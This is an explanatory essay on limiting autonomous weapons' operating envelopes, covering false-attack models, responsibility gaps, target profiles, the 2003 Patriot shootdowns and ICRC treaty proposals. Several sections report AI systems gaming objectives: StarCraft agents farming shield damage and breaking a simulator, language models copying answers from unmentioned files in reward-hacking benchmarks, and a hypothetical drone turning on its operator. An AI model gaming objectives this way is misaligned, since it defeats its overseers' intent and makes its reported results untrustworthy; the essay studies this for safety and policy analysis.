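# Limiting where, when, what and how an autonomous weapon may attack: effects on unanticipated engagements, responsibility and military effectiveness

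## Why a weapon can attack in ways its deployers never considered

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention in those tasks. Many states use a similar characterisation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, counts mines, close-in defences against incoming missiles and certain loitering munitions among such weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, adds that autonomous weapons need not use artificial intelligence.

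Nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes. Its deployers, meaning the people who plan, authorise and launch a mission, above all the commander, make their decisions beforehand. Sensors and software then determine what the weapon hits and when. Usually it will be something the deployers had in mind. In case it is not, they can limit before launch what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how many times and by what means. Armed forces already do much of this. According to the ICRC, they typically use autonomous weapons only against things like missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a human watching who can step in. The ICRC also sees a trend towards wider target lists and looser conditions of use, which makes it worth asking how much the limits achieve.

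### An objective in place of a target

The deployers of an autonomous weapon give it an objective, such as destroying the air-defence radar operating in a certain valley, and a target class, the category of object (here, air-defence radars) from which the weapon itself picks what to attack. Its software uses a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a member of the target class, such as a shape, a heat signature or a type of radio emission. Anything that matches the profile can trigger a strike. The user therefore chooses neither the specific target nor the precise time or place of the attack, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021), a statement to government experts in Geneva. The ICRC's definition excludes a missile that an operator has locked onto a particular vehicle, even if the missile steers itself all the way in, because a person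 picked that vehicle.

The software identifies targets by a profile, which never exactly matches the class of targets the deployer has in mind. An airport's approach radar may match a profile written for military radars, and an enemy can build a decoy that matches it too. The ICRC lists spoofing, hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the hazards that make these systems less reliable in war than in peacetime. Even when the match is correct, the target's surroundings may have changed. A radar that stood in an empty field at launch may be parked beside a clinic an hour later.

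Even a simple weapon, such as a mine with a pressure plate, can cause surprises like these. Software can cause another kind when it searches possible courses of action for one that scores well against its objective. Suppose the designers of a radar-hunting weapon define success as the radar no longer transmitting. The weapon could achieve that by hitting the antenna, the generator, or the power line that also feeds a village. The designers were thinking of the antenna and may not have noticed that their definition allowed the other targets.

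### Specification gaming

Machine learning researchers use the term "specification gaming" for meeting an objective as written but in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020 (*Specification gaming*). Most come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in AI systems, most of them directly from the researchers involved. One account, from Mikayel Samvelyan, concerns simulated combat in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a test based on the war game StarCraft II in which separate learning agents control the individual units of an army and have to coordinate their attacks. Winning a battle takes many steps, so the designers also rewarded the agents along the way for inflicting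 damage, measured as the enemy's loss of hit points or shield points. The shields of one faction, the Protoss, grow back. Against Protoss units, the agents learned to stop short of killing an enemy, let its shield recover and shoot the shield down again, because repeating this cycle earned more reward than a kill. After the researchers closed this loophole, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

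The software had not malfunctioned. The designers presumably knew that damage earned reward and that Protoss shields regenerate, but they had not put the two facts together. Dharna and colleagues draw this kind of lesson from a similar case in a boat-racing game: a reward has to be analysed along with the whole environment in which the agent pursues it. A deployer could therefore read a weapon's objective carefully and still not know what that objective permits, since that depends on the terrain, the enemy and whatever else is in the area.

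Better software does not solve the problem. Krakovna and colleagues write that a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the objective, where a weaker one would have produced something close to what the designer wanted. The errors are often assumptions nobody made consciously, "details that simply never occurred to the designer". The same kind of search also produces welcome surprises, such as AlphaGo's move in its second match game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts at first could not understand and which proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues place the good and bad surprises on one spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell them apart. An armed force that buys a weapon able to find approaches its planners missed would presumably want to keep the good surprises.

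No public account has turned up of a fielded weapon gaming its objective, but that is weak evidence that it has never happened. A News, a Turkish news channel, noted in its November 2026 coverage of the Geneva negotiations that public information does not always establish how far humans were involved in individual attacks. An outsider who cannot tell whether a person chose the target can hardly tell whether software gamed an objective. The lack of accounts may also be due to something more reassuring, which is that a weapon that fires at the first thing to match a fixed profile does very little searching and so has few opportunities to find a loophole. The StarCraft agents, by contrast, had repeated battles in which to learn theirs. The experiments show what can happen when software optimises hard for a flawed objective, but they do not measure how often it would happen in the field.

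One widely shared example of a drone attacking its own operator is hypothetical, and nobody ran the test it describes. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society summit about a simulated drone tasked with destroying surface-to-air missile sites. In the fact-checking site PolitiFact's account of the story, the drone attacked its operator for refusing permission to strike, and after further training to leave the operator alone, it destroyed the communication tower instead. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* records that Hamilton later said he had misspoken and was describing a thought experiment.

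### Who answers for the attack

When a weapon attacks something nobody had in mind, it may be unclear who is responsible. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that ordinary practice cannot settle who is responsible when a learning machine does harm. People are responsible for what they control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and having a real choice among alternatives. With most machines, the operator is responsible while the machine runs as its manual specifies, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias then imagines a Mars vehicle that remembers how hard each kind of terrain was to cross, steers by those memories, and drives into a hole. The operator did not command this, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but what the vehicle learned on Mars misled it. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war, using the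 example of an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow argues that the programmers could not predict the choice and may have warned the buyer that bad choices were possible, that the commander did not control it, and that punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. He holds that a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons is wrong. The term "responsibility gap" is now used for any harm for which someone should answer but for which it would be unfair to hold any human responsible.

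The natural reply is that whoever deploys the weapon is responsible for what it does, and Sparrow reports that armed forces prefer this view. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that shells will land off target and remains responsible if they kill the wrong people. On this view, the same is true of an officer who launches a machine she cannot fully predict. Others have developed the reply further. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, places responsibility within the military chain of command. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, let a person of high enough standing accept it in advance, like signing a blank cheque. Sparrow largely accepts the reply for the weapons of his day, which he considers comparable to other long-range weapons that can go awry. His objection applies to machines with something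 like beliefs and ends of their own, a condition that a munition is unlikely to meet.

But an engagement that nobody anticipated weakens this reply even when the machine has no mind. A gunner knows roughly how widely shells scatter around an aim point and can check on a map what lies within that area, so she knows what risk she is accepting. The officer who launches the radar-hunting weapon has accepted that it may mistake one vehicle for another, but she never considered that it might silence the radar by cutting the power to a village. The weapon hit exactly what its software selected, so the attack was not a miss either. Accepting "whatever the weapon might do" is too broad to have any particular connection to this attack, and it fails Matthias's condition that a responsible person must know the relevant facts. The officer may still deserve blame for launching something she understood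 so poorly, but that is blame for the launch, and she would deserve just as much if the weapon had come down harmlessly in a field.

### The operating envelope

Limits set before launch affect this difficulty because they change how much the officer has to think of. A weapon's operating envelope is the full set of limits within which it may act on one mission, and each limit is a bound. The five kinds of bound restrict target class, area, duration, number of engagements and permitted actions. The first four follow the ICRC's 2021 recommendations to limit types of target and the duration, geographical scope and scale of use. The fifth covers how the weapon may attack, such as from which direction or with what warhead setting, and it matters more as designers leave more of those choices to the machine. Sparrow describes the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), an American munition then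 in development, which would select one of three warhead configurations for each attack. A deployer could bound that choice by fixing the configuration before launch.

The effect of bounds is easier to state with two sets. The reachable set, R, contains every engagement the weapon could carry out within its bounds. The considered set, C, contains the engagements the deployer had in mind and accepted before launch, under some description. An unanticipated engagement is one that belongs to R but not to C, so the set of them is

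U = R − C

Tightening a bound removes engagements from R. Planning adds engagements to C, as when deployers study the map, run simulations, or ask an engineer what else would satisfy the objective. Either can shrink U, and if R lies inside C, U is empty.

Membership of R depends on how the sensors and software would really behave, whatever the wording of the order. Even if the weapon is restricted to air-defence radars, the airport's radar is in R if it matches the profile. For C, what matters is how the deployer describes the strikes. No commander pictures every possible strike individually, or needs to, because "any air-defence radar of this type, in this valley, away from buildings" covers a great many at once. But the description must be narrow enough for someone to judge the strikes by it. "Anything that silences the radar" would put every way of meeting the objective in C without the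 deployer having considered any of them.

The ICRC reads international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, as requiring U to be close to empty. On its reading, before activating a weapon, commanders must assess the lawfulness of all the strikes it might make, whoever or whatever triggers them, across the whole area and period of operation. They must also allow for any relevant change of circumstances they could reasonably foresee. In the terms above, R must lie inside C, and every engagement in R must be lawful. The ICRC thinks commanders can do this only under strict constraints on the weapon and its surroundings. In effect, planning alone will not expand C enough to cover R, so R must be reduced.

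### A radar hunt under two envelopes

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose its deployers want to destroy one mobile air-defence radar, whose position they knew a short while ago. The munition searches 100 square kilometres an hour, and the deployers can launch it under either of two envelopes. The figures are illustrative.

| | Wide envelope | Tight envelope |
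|---|---|---|
| Area | 200 square km | 50 square km |
| Duration | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Ground the munition can search in that time | 200 square km | 50 square km |

Under either envelope, the munition has just enough time to sweep its whole area once. If the areas are circles around the radar's last known position, the wide one has a radius of about 8 km and the tight one about 4 km. These sizes are plausible because the LOCAAS design that Sparrow describes was to search 33 square miles (about 85 square km), an area between the two. Both envelopes have the same target class, and the munition can attack only once because it destroys itself when it strikes.

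Suppose the deployers have considered and accepted strikes on the radar while it transmits from open country or moves along a road. They have not thought about an airport 6 km from the centre, whose radar matches the profile, or a small town 3 km out where the crew might park for cover. Under the wide envelope, both places are in the reachable set. The tight envelope excludes the airport, even though nobody thought of it, but still includes the town. A strike there stays unanticipated until somebody looks at the map before launch and either accepts such a strike or adds a bound that rules it out.

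## How much a smaller envelope reduces unanticipated engagements

The more ground a radar-hunting munition searches, the more things it passes that it could mistake for a radar. In the early 2000s, engineers at the Air Force Institute of Technology, the US Air Force's graduate school, modeled how quickly that risk grows with area. Their model gives a good idea of how much a smaller envelope reduces mistaken identity. It is a poor guide to a weapon whose software compares plans and picks the best, because the software can pick a plan that exploits a loophole in its objective even if only one loophole is left.

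### Mistakes per square kilometre

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, models a munition that searches an area and attacks the first object its software recognises as a target. Some objects on the ground are "false targets", close enough to the real thing in size or shape that they could fool the software. Let η be the number of false targets per square kilometre, and p the probability that the munition attacks one when it comes across it. The false attack rate is

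α = η × p

which is the expected number of attacks on wrong objects per square kilometre searched. With one false target in every 50 square km and a 5% chance of mistaking it for a radar, α is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001.

Over an area A, the expected number of false attacks is αA. Jacques assumes that false targets lie at random across the area, so the number of false attacks follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate. The chance of no false attack is exp(−αA), and therefore

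P(at least one false attack) = 1 − exp(−αA)

The table applies this to the two envelopes of the radar hunt, which cover 200 and 50 square km. The lowest rate is illustrative. Jacques used the other two in simulations, and they do not describe any fielded weapon.

| False attacks per square km (α) | Wide: expected number | Wide: chance of at least one | Tight: expected number | Tight: chance of at least one |
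|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 63% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.05 | 10 | over 99% | 2.5 | 92% |

Since the munition can attack only once, the expected number counts the false targets it would report if it kept flying and never dived.

The tight envelope has a quarter of the area, so it always cuts the expected number of false attacks to a quarter. The chance of at least one false attack falls by nearly as much when α is 0.001, but hardly at all when α is 0.05, because even the small area then holds more than enough to fool the munition. Shrinking the area therefore works best for a weapon that is already fairly reliable in the terrain where it will fly. Deployers can also use the formula to calculate how large an area they can search at a given risk. For a 1% chance of a false attack, the limit is about 10 square km when α is 0.001 and about 2 square km when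 it is 0.005.

These percentages are somewhat too high if the real radar is in the area, because the munition may hit it first and then be unable to attack anything else. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, derive the probability of a mistaken attack when there is one real target, equally likely to be anywhere in the area. If the munition recognises the radar in 80% of encounters and α is 0.001, their formula gives about 11% for the wide envelope and 3% for the tight one. The benefit of the smaller area is almost the same.

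### What the model assumes

The simple formula assumes an even density of false targets, independent errors and no adversary. All three assumptions can fail badly.

Density depends on the place as much as on the weapon. Jacques expects a much lower false attack rate for a munition searching for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for one searching for a command van around a highway intersection. A rate measured on a desert test range may therefore be far too low for a valley with roads and towns.

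The reduction also depends on where the false targets are within the area. If half of the wide envelope's 0.2 expected false attacks come from the airport 6 km out and the rest are spread evenly, the tight envelope excludes the airport and lowers the chance of a false attack to about 2.5%. If half come from the town 3 km out instead, the tight envelope still contains the town and the chance is about 12%. The formula gives 5% in both cases because it uses only the average rate. Kish and colleagues let the density vary along the flight and add up the risk place by place, which deployers with a good map could also do.

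Jacques shows with an example why two munitions' errors about the same object are not independent. He supposes that 60% of false targets are of a kind that a munition mistakes for a real target 5% of the time, 10% are of a kind it mistakes 10% of the time, and 30% are of a kind it mistakes 20% of the time. On average, a munition attacks 10% of the false targets it meets. But if one munition has already mistaken an object for a target, the object is probably of a kind that is easily mistaken, and the chance that a second munition makes the same error is 14.5%. If deployers require two munitions to agree before either attacks, both will be wrong about a false target 1.45% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. That is still far below the 10% error rate of a single munition.

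An adversary can raise α on purpose, and has the most reason to do so where the munition will search. Suppose the enemy puts ten decoys inside the tight envelope, each with a 10% chance of fooling the munition. The decoys add one expected false attack and raise the chance of at least one from 5% to about 65%. A deployer who relied on a rate from peacetime trials would have no warning of this.

False attacks are also not exactly the same as unanticipated engagements. Deployers may have considered and accepted the chance that the munition hits a decoy. And a strike on the right radar is unanticipated, but not a false attack, if the radar is parked beside a clinic that nobody thought about. Similar reasoning still applies to cases like the clinic. As long as the locations of such surprises are unrelated to the weapon's purpose, a munition that covers less ground will encounter fewer of them.

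### Why the model fails for an optimiser

Software that searches for a good plan does not encounter surprises in this way, because it looks for plans with high scores, and plans that exploit a loophole in its objective score highly.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the munition's software can choose among 1,000 plans, each a combination of approach, timing and aim point. The deployers never considered ten of these plans, such as cutting the village's power line. These ten also score highest, perhaps because a power line is easier to hit than a mobile radar. A maximiser, which always picks the highest-scoring plan, would choose one of the ten every time, compared with 1% of the time for software that picked at random.

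Now suppose the deployers add bounds that exclude nine of the ten. The random chooser's risk falls to 1 in 991, or about 0.1%. The maximiser still picks the tenth plan every time, so its risk stays at 100%. If the deployers exclude that plan too, its risk falls to zero.

A maximiser therefore picks an unanticipated plan only if the best one in the reachable set outscores the best intended one. A bound need not exclude unanticipated plans with lower scores, because the software will never pick them. But a bound can make things worse if it excludes the best intended plan. Suppose that plan scores 90, a gamed plan 85 and the second-best intended plan 80. Without further limits, the software does what the deployers want. If they shorten the flight time and this happens to rule out the plan that scores 90, the software switches to the gamed plan.

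Real systems usually examine only some of the possible plans and choose the best of those, so few are pure maximisers. The next table shows the chance that a system searching this way chooses a gamed plan, assuming that it draws plans at random, possibly drawing some more than once, and that gamed plans outscore all others.

| Plans examined | Ten gamed plans among 1,000 | One gamed plan among 991 |
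|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 64% |
| All of them | 100% | 100% |

Excluding nine of the ten gamed plans reduces the risk a lot while the search is shallow. In effect, the software has to search about ten times as hard to be as risky as it was before. This protects a munition with a small onboard computer, but the protection shrinks as planning software improves. An armed force could lose most of it in a routine software upgrade without changing any of the bounds. This is one reason to consider software that chooses at random among good plans instead of always taking the best.

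A smaller area helps less against a maximiser when the wide envelope contains more loopholes. Suppose each gamed plan relies on something at a particular place, and these places lie at random within the wide envelope. The tight envelope has a quarter of the area, so it has a 75% chance of excluding any one of them. If there is one gamed plan, the maximiser's risk falls from 100% to 25%, in proportion to the area. If there are ten, the chance of excluding them all is 0.75 to the power of ten, or about 6%, so the maximiser's risk is still about 94%. Deployers rarely know how many loopholes there are, and more capable systems probably have more available. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) quotes a former head of the team behind the Qwen language models, who warns that better tools make a model more useful but also give it more to exploit.

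Limits on an autonomous weapon reduce random errors roughly in proportion to what they exclude, at least while the risk is small. They reliably stop the weapon from gaming its objective only if they exclude every gamed solution that scores higher than the intended ones.

The StarCraft agents that broke the simulator after researchers closed their first loophole are a small example of the tenth plan turning up. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) followed the same process for much longer. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model in simulated rule systems, such as those for drug patents and airline tickets. Whenever the model found a profitable strategy that complied with the rules but defeated their purpose, the set-up wrote a patch and added it to the rules. They repeated this for 100 rounds in five of the simulations, and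 new loopholes accumulated until the end. Many of the patches had blocked the wording of a strategy but not the mechanism that made it work. Multiplying penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many known loopholes the model eventually found.

This counts less against physical bounds than it first appears to, because the patches were sentences. A model can comply with the letter of a sentence in many ways, but a physical limit on where a munition can fly has no wording to exploit. In most of the five simulations the best scores also came early, so the model gained less from the later loopholes. Liu and colleagues treat their results only as evidence that the mechanism exists, because a language model stood in for the institutions.

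### What testing can say about the loopholes that remain

Testing works well for random error. Jacques suggests using captive flights, in which an aircraft carries the sensor over real objects without releasing the munition, to estimate how often the software mistakes a false target for a real one. Each object the sensor passes improves the estimate, which engineers can then combine with the density of false targets in the terrain they expect.

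Testing can reveal a loophole that a system could game, but it is much harder to show that none is left. The recent measurements of gaming come from language models that carry out office and programming tasks. These differ greatly from a munition, so the rates do not carry over, but the experiments show how a capable software system behaves when a shortcut is available.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models from four companies on tasks that a model could complete honestly but that also offered shortcuts. One task was to search a large log file for certain records. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model instead copied the answers from a file that the instructions had not mentioned. Across all tasks, the share of runs in which a model used an exploit ranged from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning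 Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) used eight settings, five of which had nothing to do with programming. Every frontier model they tested gamed its instructions at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32% to 170%.

If gaming comes from search, more thinking should produce more of it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a weak effect. All six models they compared gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, although in three cases the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning at all. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly all the newer models tested still looked for a shortcut on hard tasks after it was no longer available,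 though they rarely did so on easy ones.

Thaman closed some of the routes by restricting which files the models could read, protecting the parts of the system that scored their work, and adding checks between steps. Exploits fell from 6.5% of runs to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). A strict maximiser would not have improved like that while any exploit remained. These models behave more like the partial searchers in the second table, for which an incomplete set of bounds is still well worth having.

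But a clean test record is compatible with a good deal of gaming. Even for the two models with no exploits, Thaman's sample is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.3%. After n independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. It therefore takes 300 clean trials to show that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. For a maximiser, the trials must also use different scenarios. It picks the same plan whenever it faces the same map and the same enemy, so testers who repeat one scenario 300 times learn only about that scenario.

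Their findings also apply only to scenarios as hard as the ones they tried. When Thaman gave the models harder versions of the tasks, with more data, decoys and tighter limits on time and memory, the shortcuts stayed the same but all 13 models used them more. The two that had scored zero rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, which are increases too small to mean much individually, but the pattern across all 13 is strong. It should worry anyone who tests a weapon under a generous envelope and deploys it under a tight one, because a tight envelope can make the intended way of doing the job harder while leaving a loophole as easy as before. Results from one kind of task also may not carry over to another. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which covers 21 text-based games, found that a model's rate of gaming in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

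Testers can also miss gaming in the runs they examine. *SpecBench* (2026) cites a collection of 517 recorded runs, covering 54 kinds of exploit, on which the language model GPT-5.2 had a detection rate of only 63%. Thaman therefore treats the measured rates of gaming as lower bounds. Deployers also can't rely on forbidding exploits. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular exploit, gaming fell to nearly nothing in a sales task but only slightly in the programming tasks. The researchers already knew which exploit to forbid, and they point out that deployers usually would not.

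A more promising approach is to have an optimiser look for the loopholes first. Liu and colleagues took 32 real sets of rules and removed the amendments that regulators had later made to close loopholes. Their model rediscovered 61% of those loopholes. That is impressive for an audit but not enough against a maximiser. An audit with an independent 61% chance of catching each of ten loopholes would catch all ten less than 1% of the time.

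For a weapon, the closest equivalent would be to run its planning software on a simulation of the actual mission, within that mission's bounds, and have people review the highest-scoring plans. A maximiser is easier to check this way than software that chooses at random, because its top plan in a given scenario is the one it will carry out. The deployers can accept that plan, which adds it to the considered set, or add a bound and run the software again. They would have to repeat this with the radar in different places, the roads busy or empty, and the town's power on or off, because what the munition finds on arrival will differ from any single simulation.

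## Limits on target classes

A limit on target classes rules out whole categories of unwanted plans, including ones nobody has thought of. For example, a munition that could strike only air-defence radars would not cut a village's power line, even if its software scored that plan highly. But engineers first have to define the class by features a sensor can measure, and the weapon still selects among the objects that match.

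### From a class to a profile

To turn a class into a target profile, engineers choose a sensor, a signature, a threshold and sometimes exclusions. The sensor matters most, because a weapon can only tell objects apart by what it measures. *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper by Article 36, a British non-profit that works on weapons policy, uses landmines as its simplest example. A mine with a pressure plate can distinguish objects only by the force they exert. The signature is the measurable feature used to represent the class. For a mine it is weight, for some torpedoes it is the sound of a ship, and for some anti-armour munitions it is the shape of the heat a vehicle gives off.

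The threshold sets how strong the signature must be to trigger the weapon. In Article 36's example, an anti-personnel mine explodes under anything heavier than 10 kg and an anti-vehicle mine under anything heavier than 150 kg. The higher threshold prevents most people on foot from setting off the mine, but it doesn't protect a farmer on a tractor, because tractors and army trucks are both heavy and no pressure setting can separate them. The lower threshold includes children and livestock as well as soldiers. Article 36 adds that an unintended result becomes more likely the longer a weapon operates and the more objects it encounters.

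An exclusion instructs the weapon not to attack something that otherwise matches its target profile, as in "attack a vehicle of this shape unless a medical emblem is close by". Engineers then need a second profile for the emblem and a definition of "close by", and both can be wrong. Article 36 also objects that the law presumes an object is civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of exclusions protects only what the software recognises. Civilians would therefore have to make themselves recognisable. Fighters who learn that a red cross stops the weapon also have a reason to paint one on their own trucks.

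A target profile such as "heavier than 10 kg" is easy to understand, but when software learns a profile from example images, even its engineers may not know which features produce a match. The objects it mistakes for targets may not look like targets to a person. Testers can make this worse by trying the weapon only on its intended targets. Article 36 imagines a weapon that responds to the heat of vehicle engines. Testers try it on armoured vehicles, then tell a commander that it attacks armoured vehicles. According to the ICRC, activating a weapon without knowing what else could trigger it amounts to an indiscriminate attack.

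### Narrow and broad profiles

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, has a narrow target profile. It flies to an assigned area, compares the radar signals it detects with a stored library of signals from hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off its attack. Sari (2026) explains in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, which signals identify them and how certain a match must be. The Harpy determines only whether a particular emitter is one of those radars, and it does so from the emitter's signal, the same feature that defines the class. A library like this would probably have excluded the airport's approach radar in the earlier example, even if nobody had noticed the airport.

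Sari's contrasting case is modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that compares camera images with what it has learned about a type of target. In normal use, the pilot assigns each weapon a target. Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for several classes at once, such as mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery. It has to classify every vehicle it detects, rank those that qualify, divide its attack among them and track the selected targets until impact. A class as broad as "any military vehicle" would make classification harder, since an army supply truck and a delivery truck may differ only in their paint and cargo.

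How dangerous a broad profile is depends on what else is in the area. Suppose there are M military and C civilian vehicles, thoroughly mixed, and the profile matches a share m of the military ones and a share c of the civilian ones. If the weapon strikes the first match it meets, the chance that it hits a military vehicle is roughly

P(military) = mM / (mM + cC)

The table uses illustrative figures and assumes five military vehicles. The broad profile matches any warm engine. The narrow one matches 90% of military vehicles and 5% of civilian ones.

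| Civilian vehicles in the area | Broad profile: chance of a military target | Narrow profile: chance of a military target |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 82% |
| 200 | 2% | 31% |

The narrow profile is far better in both places, but near a town more than two-thirds of the vehicles it selects are still civilian. A deployer who knows only that the weapon "recognises military vehicles 90% of the time" cannot work this out.

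Narrow target profiles suit fewer missions and miss real targets whose sensor readings fall slightly outside the profile, perhaps because the enemy has modified the equipment. A designer who worries more about missing a target than about hitting the wrong one will tend to widen the profile.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system had such a profile during the invasion of Iraq. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing its two crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's findings that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and that the battery fired in self-defence.

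The Patriot crew launched the missile, so the system was not acting as an autonomous weapon in the strict sense. But the crew acted on the machine's classification and had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

The classification depended mainly on how an object flew and whether it answered an electronic challenge. The criteria were "very broad" because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them when it began descending towards the airfield. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. If the crew had waited to fire, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

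The electronic challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), excluded anything that gave the right reply from the target class. Both versions failed. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but the Tornado's equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display. The battery had not loaded the codes for the unencrypted version, which all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew also had a poor picture of the airspace.

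Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, presented the findings to Parliament and said that no single cause was to blame. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists as its first lesson that automatic systems work within the parameters people set. That seems right, because the programmers had defined the target class in a way that included an aircraft on a routine approach.

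Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft in the same war. According to The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004), reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the system misclassified a US Navy aircraft, the crew received approval to fire, and the pilot died. The two incidents destroyed two aircraft and killed three people.

The British changes after the Tornado's loss dealt mostly with the exclusion of friendly aircraft. The inquiry made 12 recommendations, including research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail and closer coordination over the use of airspace. The commander who reviewed the inquiry also recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. In 2004 the ministry reported that work on the recommendations was under way. None of the recommendations it published would have narrowed Patriot's criteria, which only the US Army could change,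 but one was for British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did.

### Allowing only military objectives by nature

Tighter engineering can stop a weapon from mistaking a Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile, but it cannot help when an object leaves the target class between launch and strike. For this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, meaning inherently military objects such as tanks, warships and military radars.

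The law allows attacks on objects that are not military by nature. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A hotel that houses troops can qualify by use, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross can qualify by purpose.

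Unlike a tank, a civilian object that becomes a target through its use can lose that status quickly. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the arms-control talks in Geneva, gives the example of a civilian bus that is a lawful target at launch because it is carrying soldiers, but has returned to purely civilian use and is full of commuters when the weapon strikes.

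The ICRC's position paper adds that objects of this kind are hard to recognise. A weapon that looks for the signature of a certain military submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But one that looks for utility trucks carrying enemy soldiers may well attack similar trucks carrying refugees, because the sensor responds to the truck, while the truck's legal status depends on who is inside.

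The case against the restriction starts from the same treaty, under which a bus full of soldiers on their way to the front can be as lawful a target as a tank. Destroying the bus may also matter more. A ban would therefore rule out some lawful attacks. It would also reward an army for moving its troops in civilian vehicles, which puts civilians in greater danger from every other weapon. The law also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, which already bars a commander from launching the weapon at the bus without being able to tell whether it will still be carrying soldiers. On this view, the only attacks the ban would newly prohibit are lawful ones.

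The ICRC partly agrees, saying that a rigorous legal review of a weapon under existing law should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. But it adds that states disagree about what existing law requires, and that a treaty would settle the matter. Its 2026 working paper goes further and describes the proposed restrictions as additional to existing law. Sari reports that some governments worry instead that new rules would cover systems they already use lawfully, so they want a narrow definition of autonomous weapons.

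Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular object under attack, so approving a class of objects does not meet it. Mobile rocket launchers are military by nature, but the object a sensor has detected may be a lorry. He therefore rejects the ICRC's view that deployers must complete verification before they activate the weapon. If he is right, a list of permitted classes solves less of the verification problem than the ICRC hopes. The case for the restriction would also be weaker if a weapon could check at the last moment whether soldiers were still on the bus, but the ICRC doubts that a general profile can capture such varied and context-dependent cues.

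The weight the bus example deserves depends on the delay between boarding and attack. Soldiers who boarded two minutes ago are probably still on board, but after two hours nobody can tell. A short time limit would therefore solve part of the problem, but not the problem of recognition, since a profile that fits this bus also fits every similar bus nearby. The restriction also rules out fewer useful attacks than it first appears to. An operator who can see the soldiers boarding can lock a missile onto that particular bus, and the ICRC does not count such a missile as an autonomous weapon. The restriction would prevent only attacks in which nobody can pick out the bus but the deployers are still confident about whatever the weapon will find, and there are probably few of these.

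### Excluding people

The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Its proposed wording covers weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents a person.

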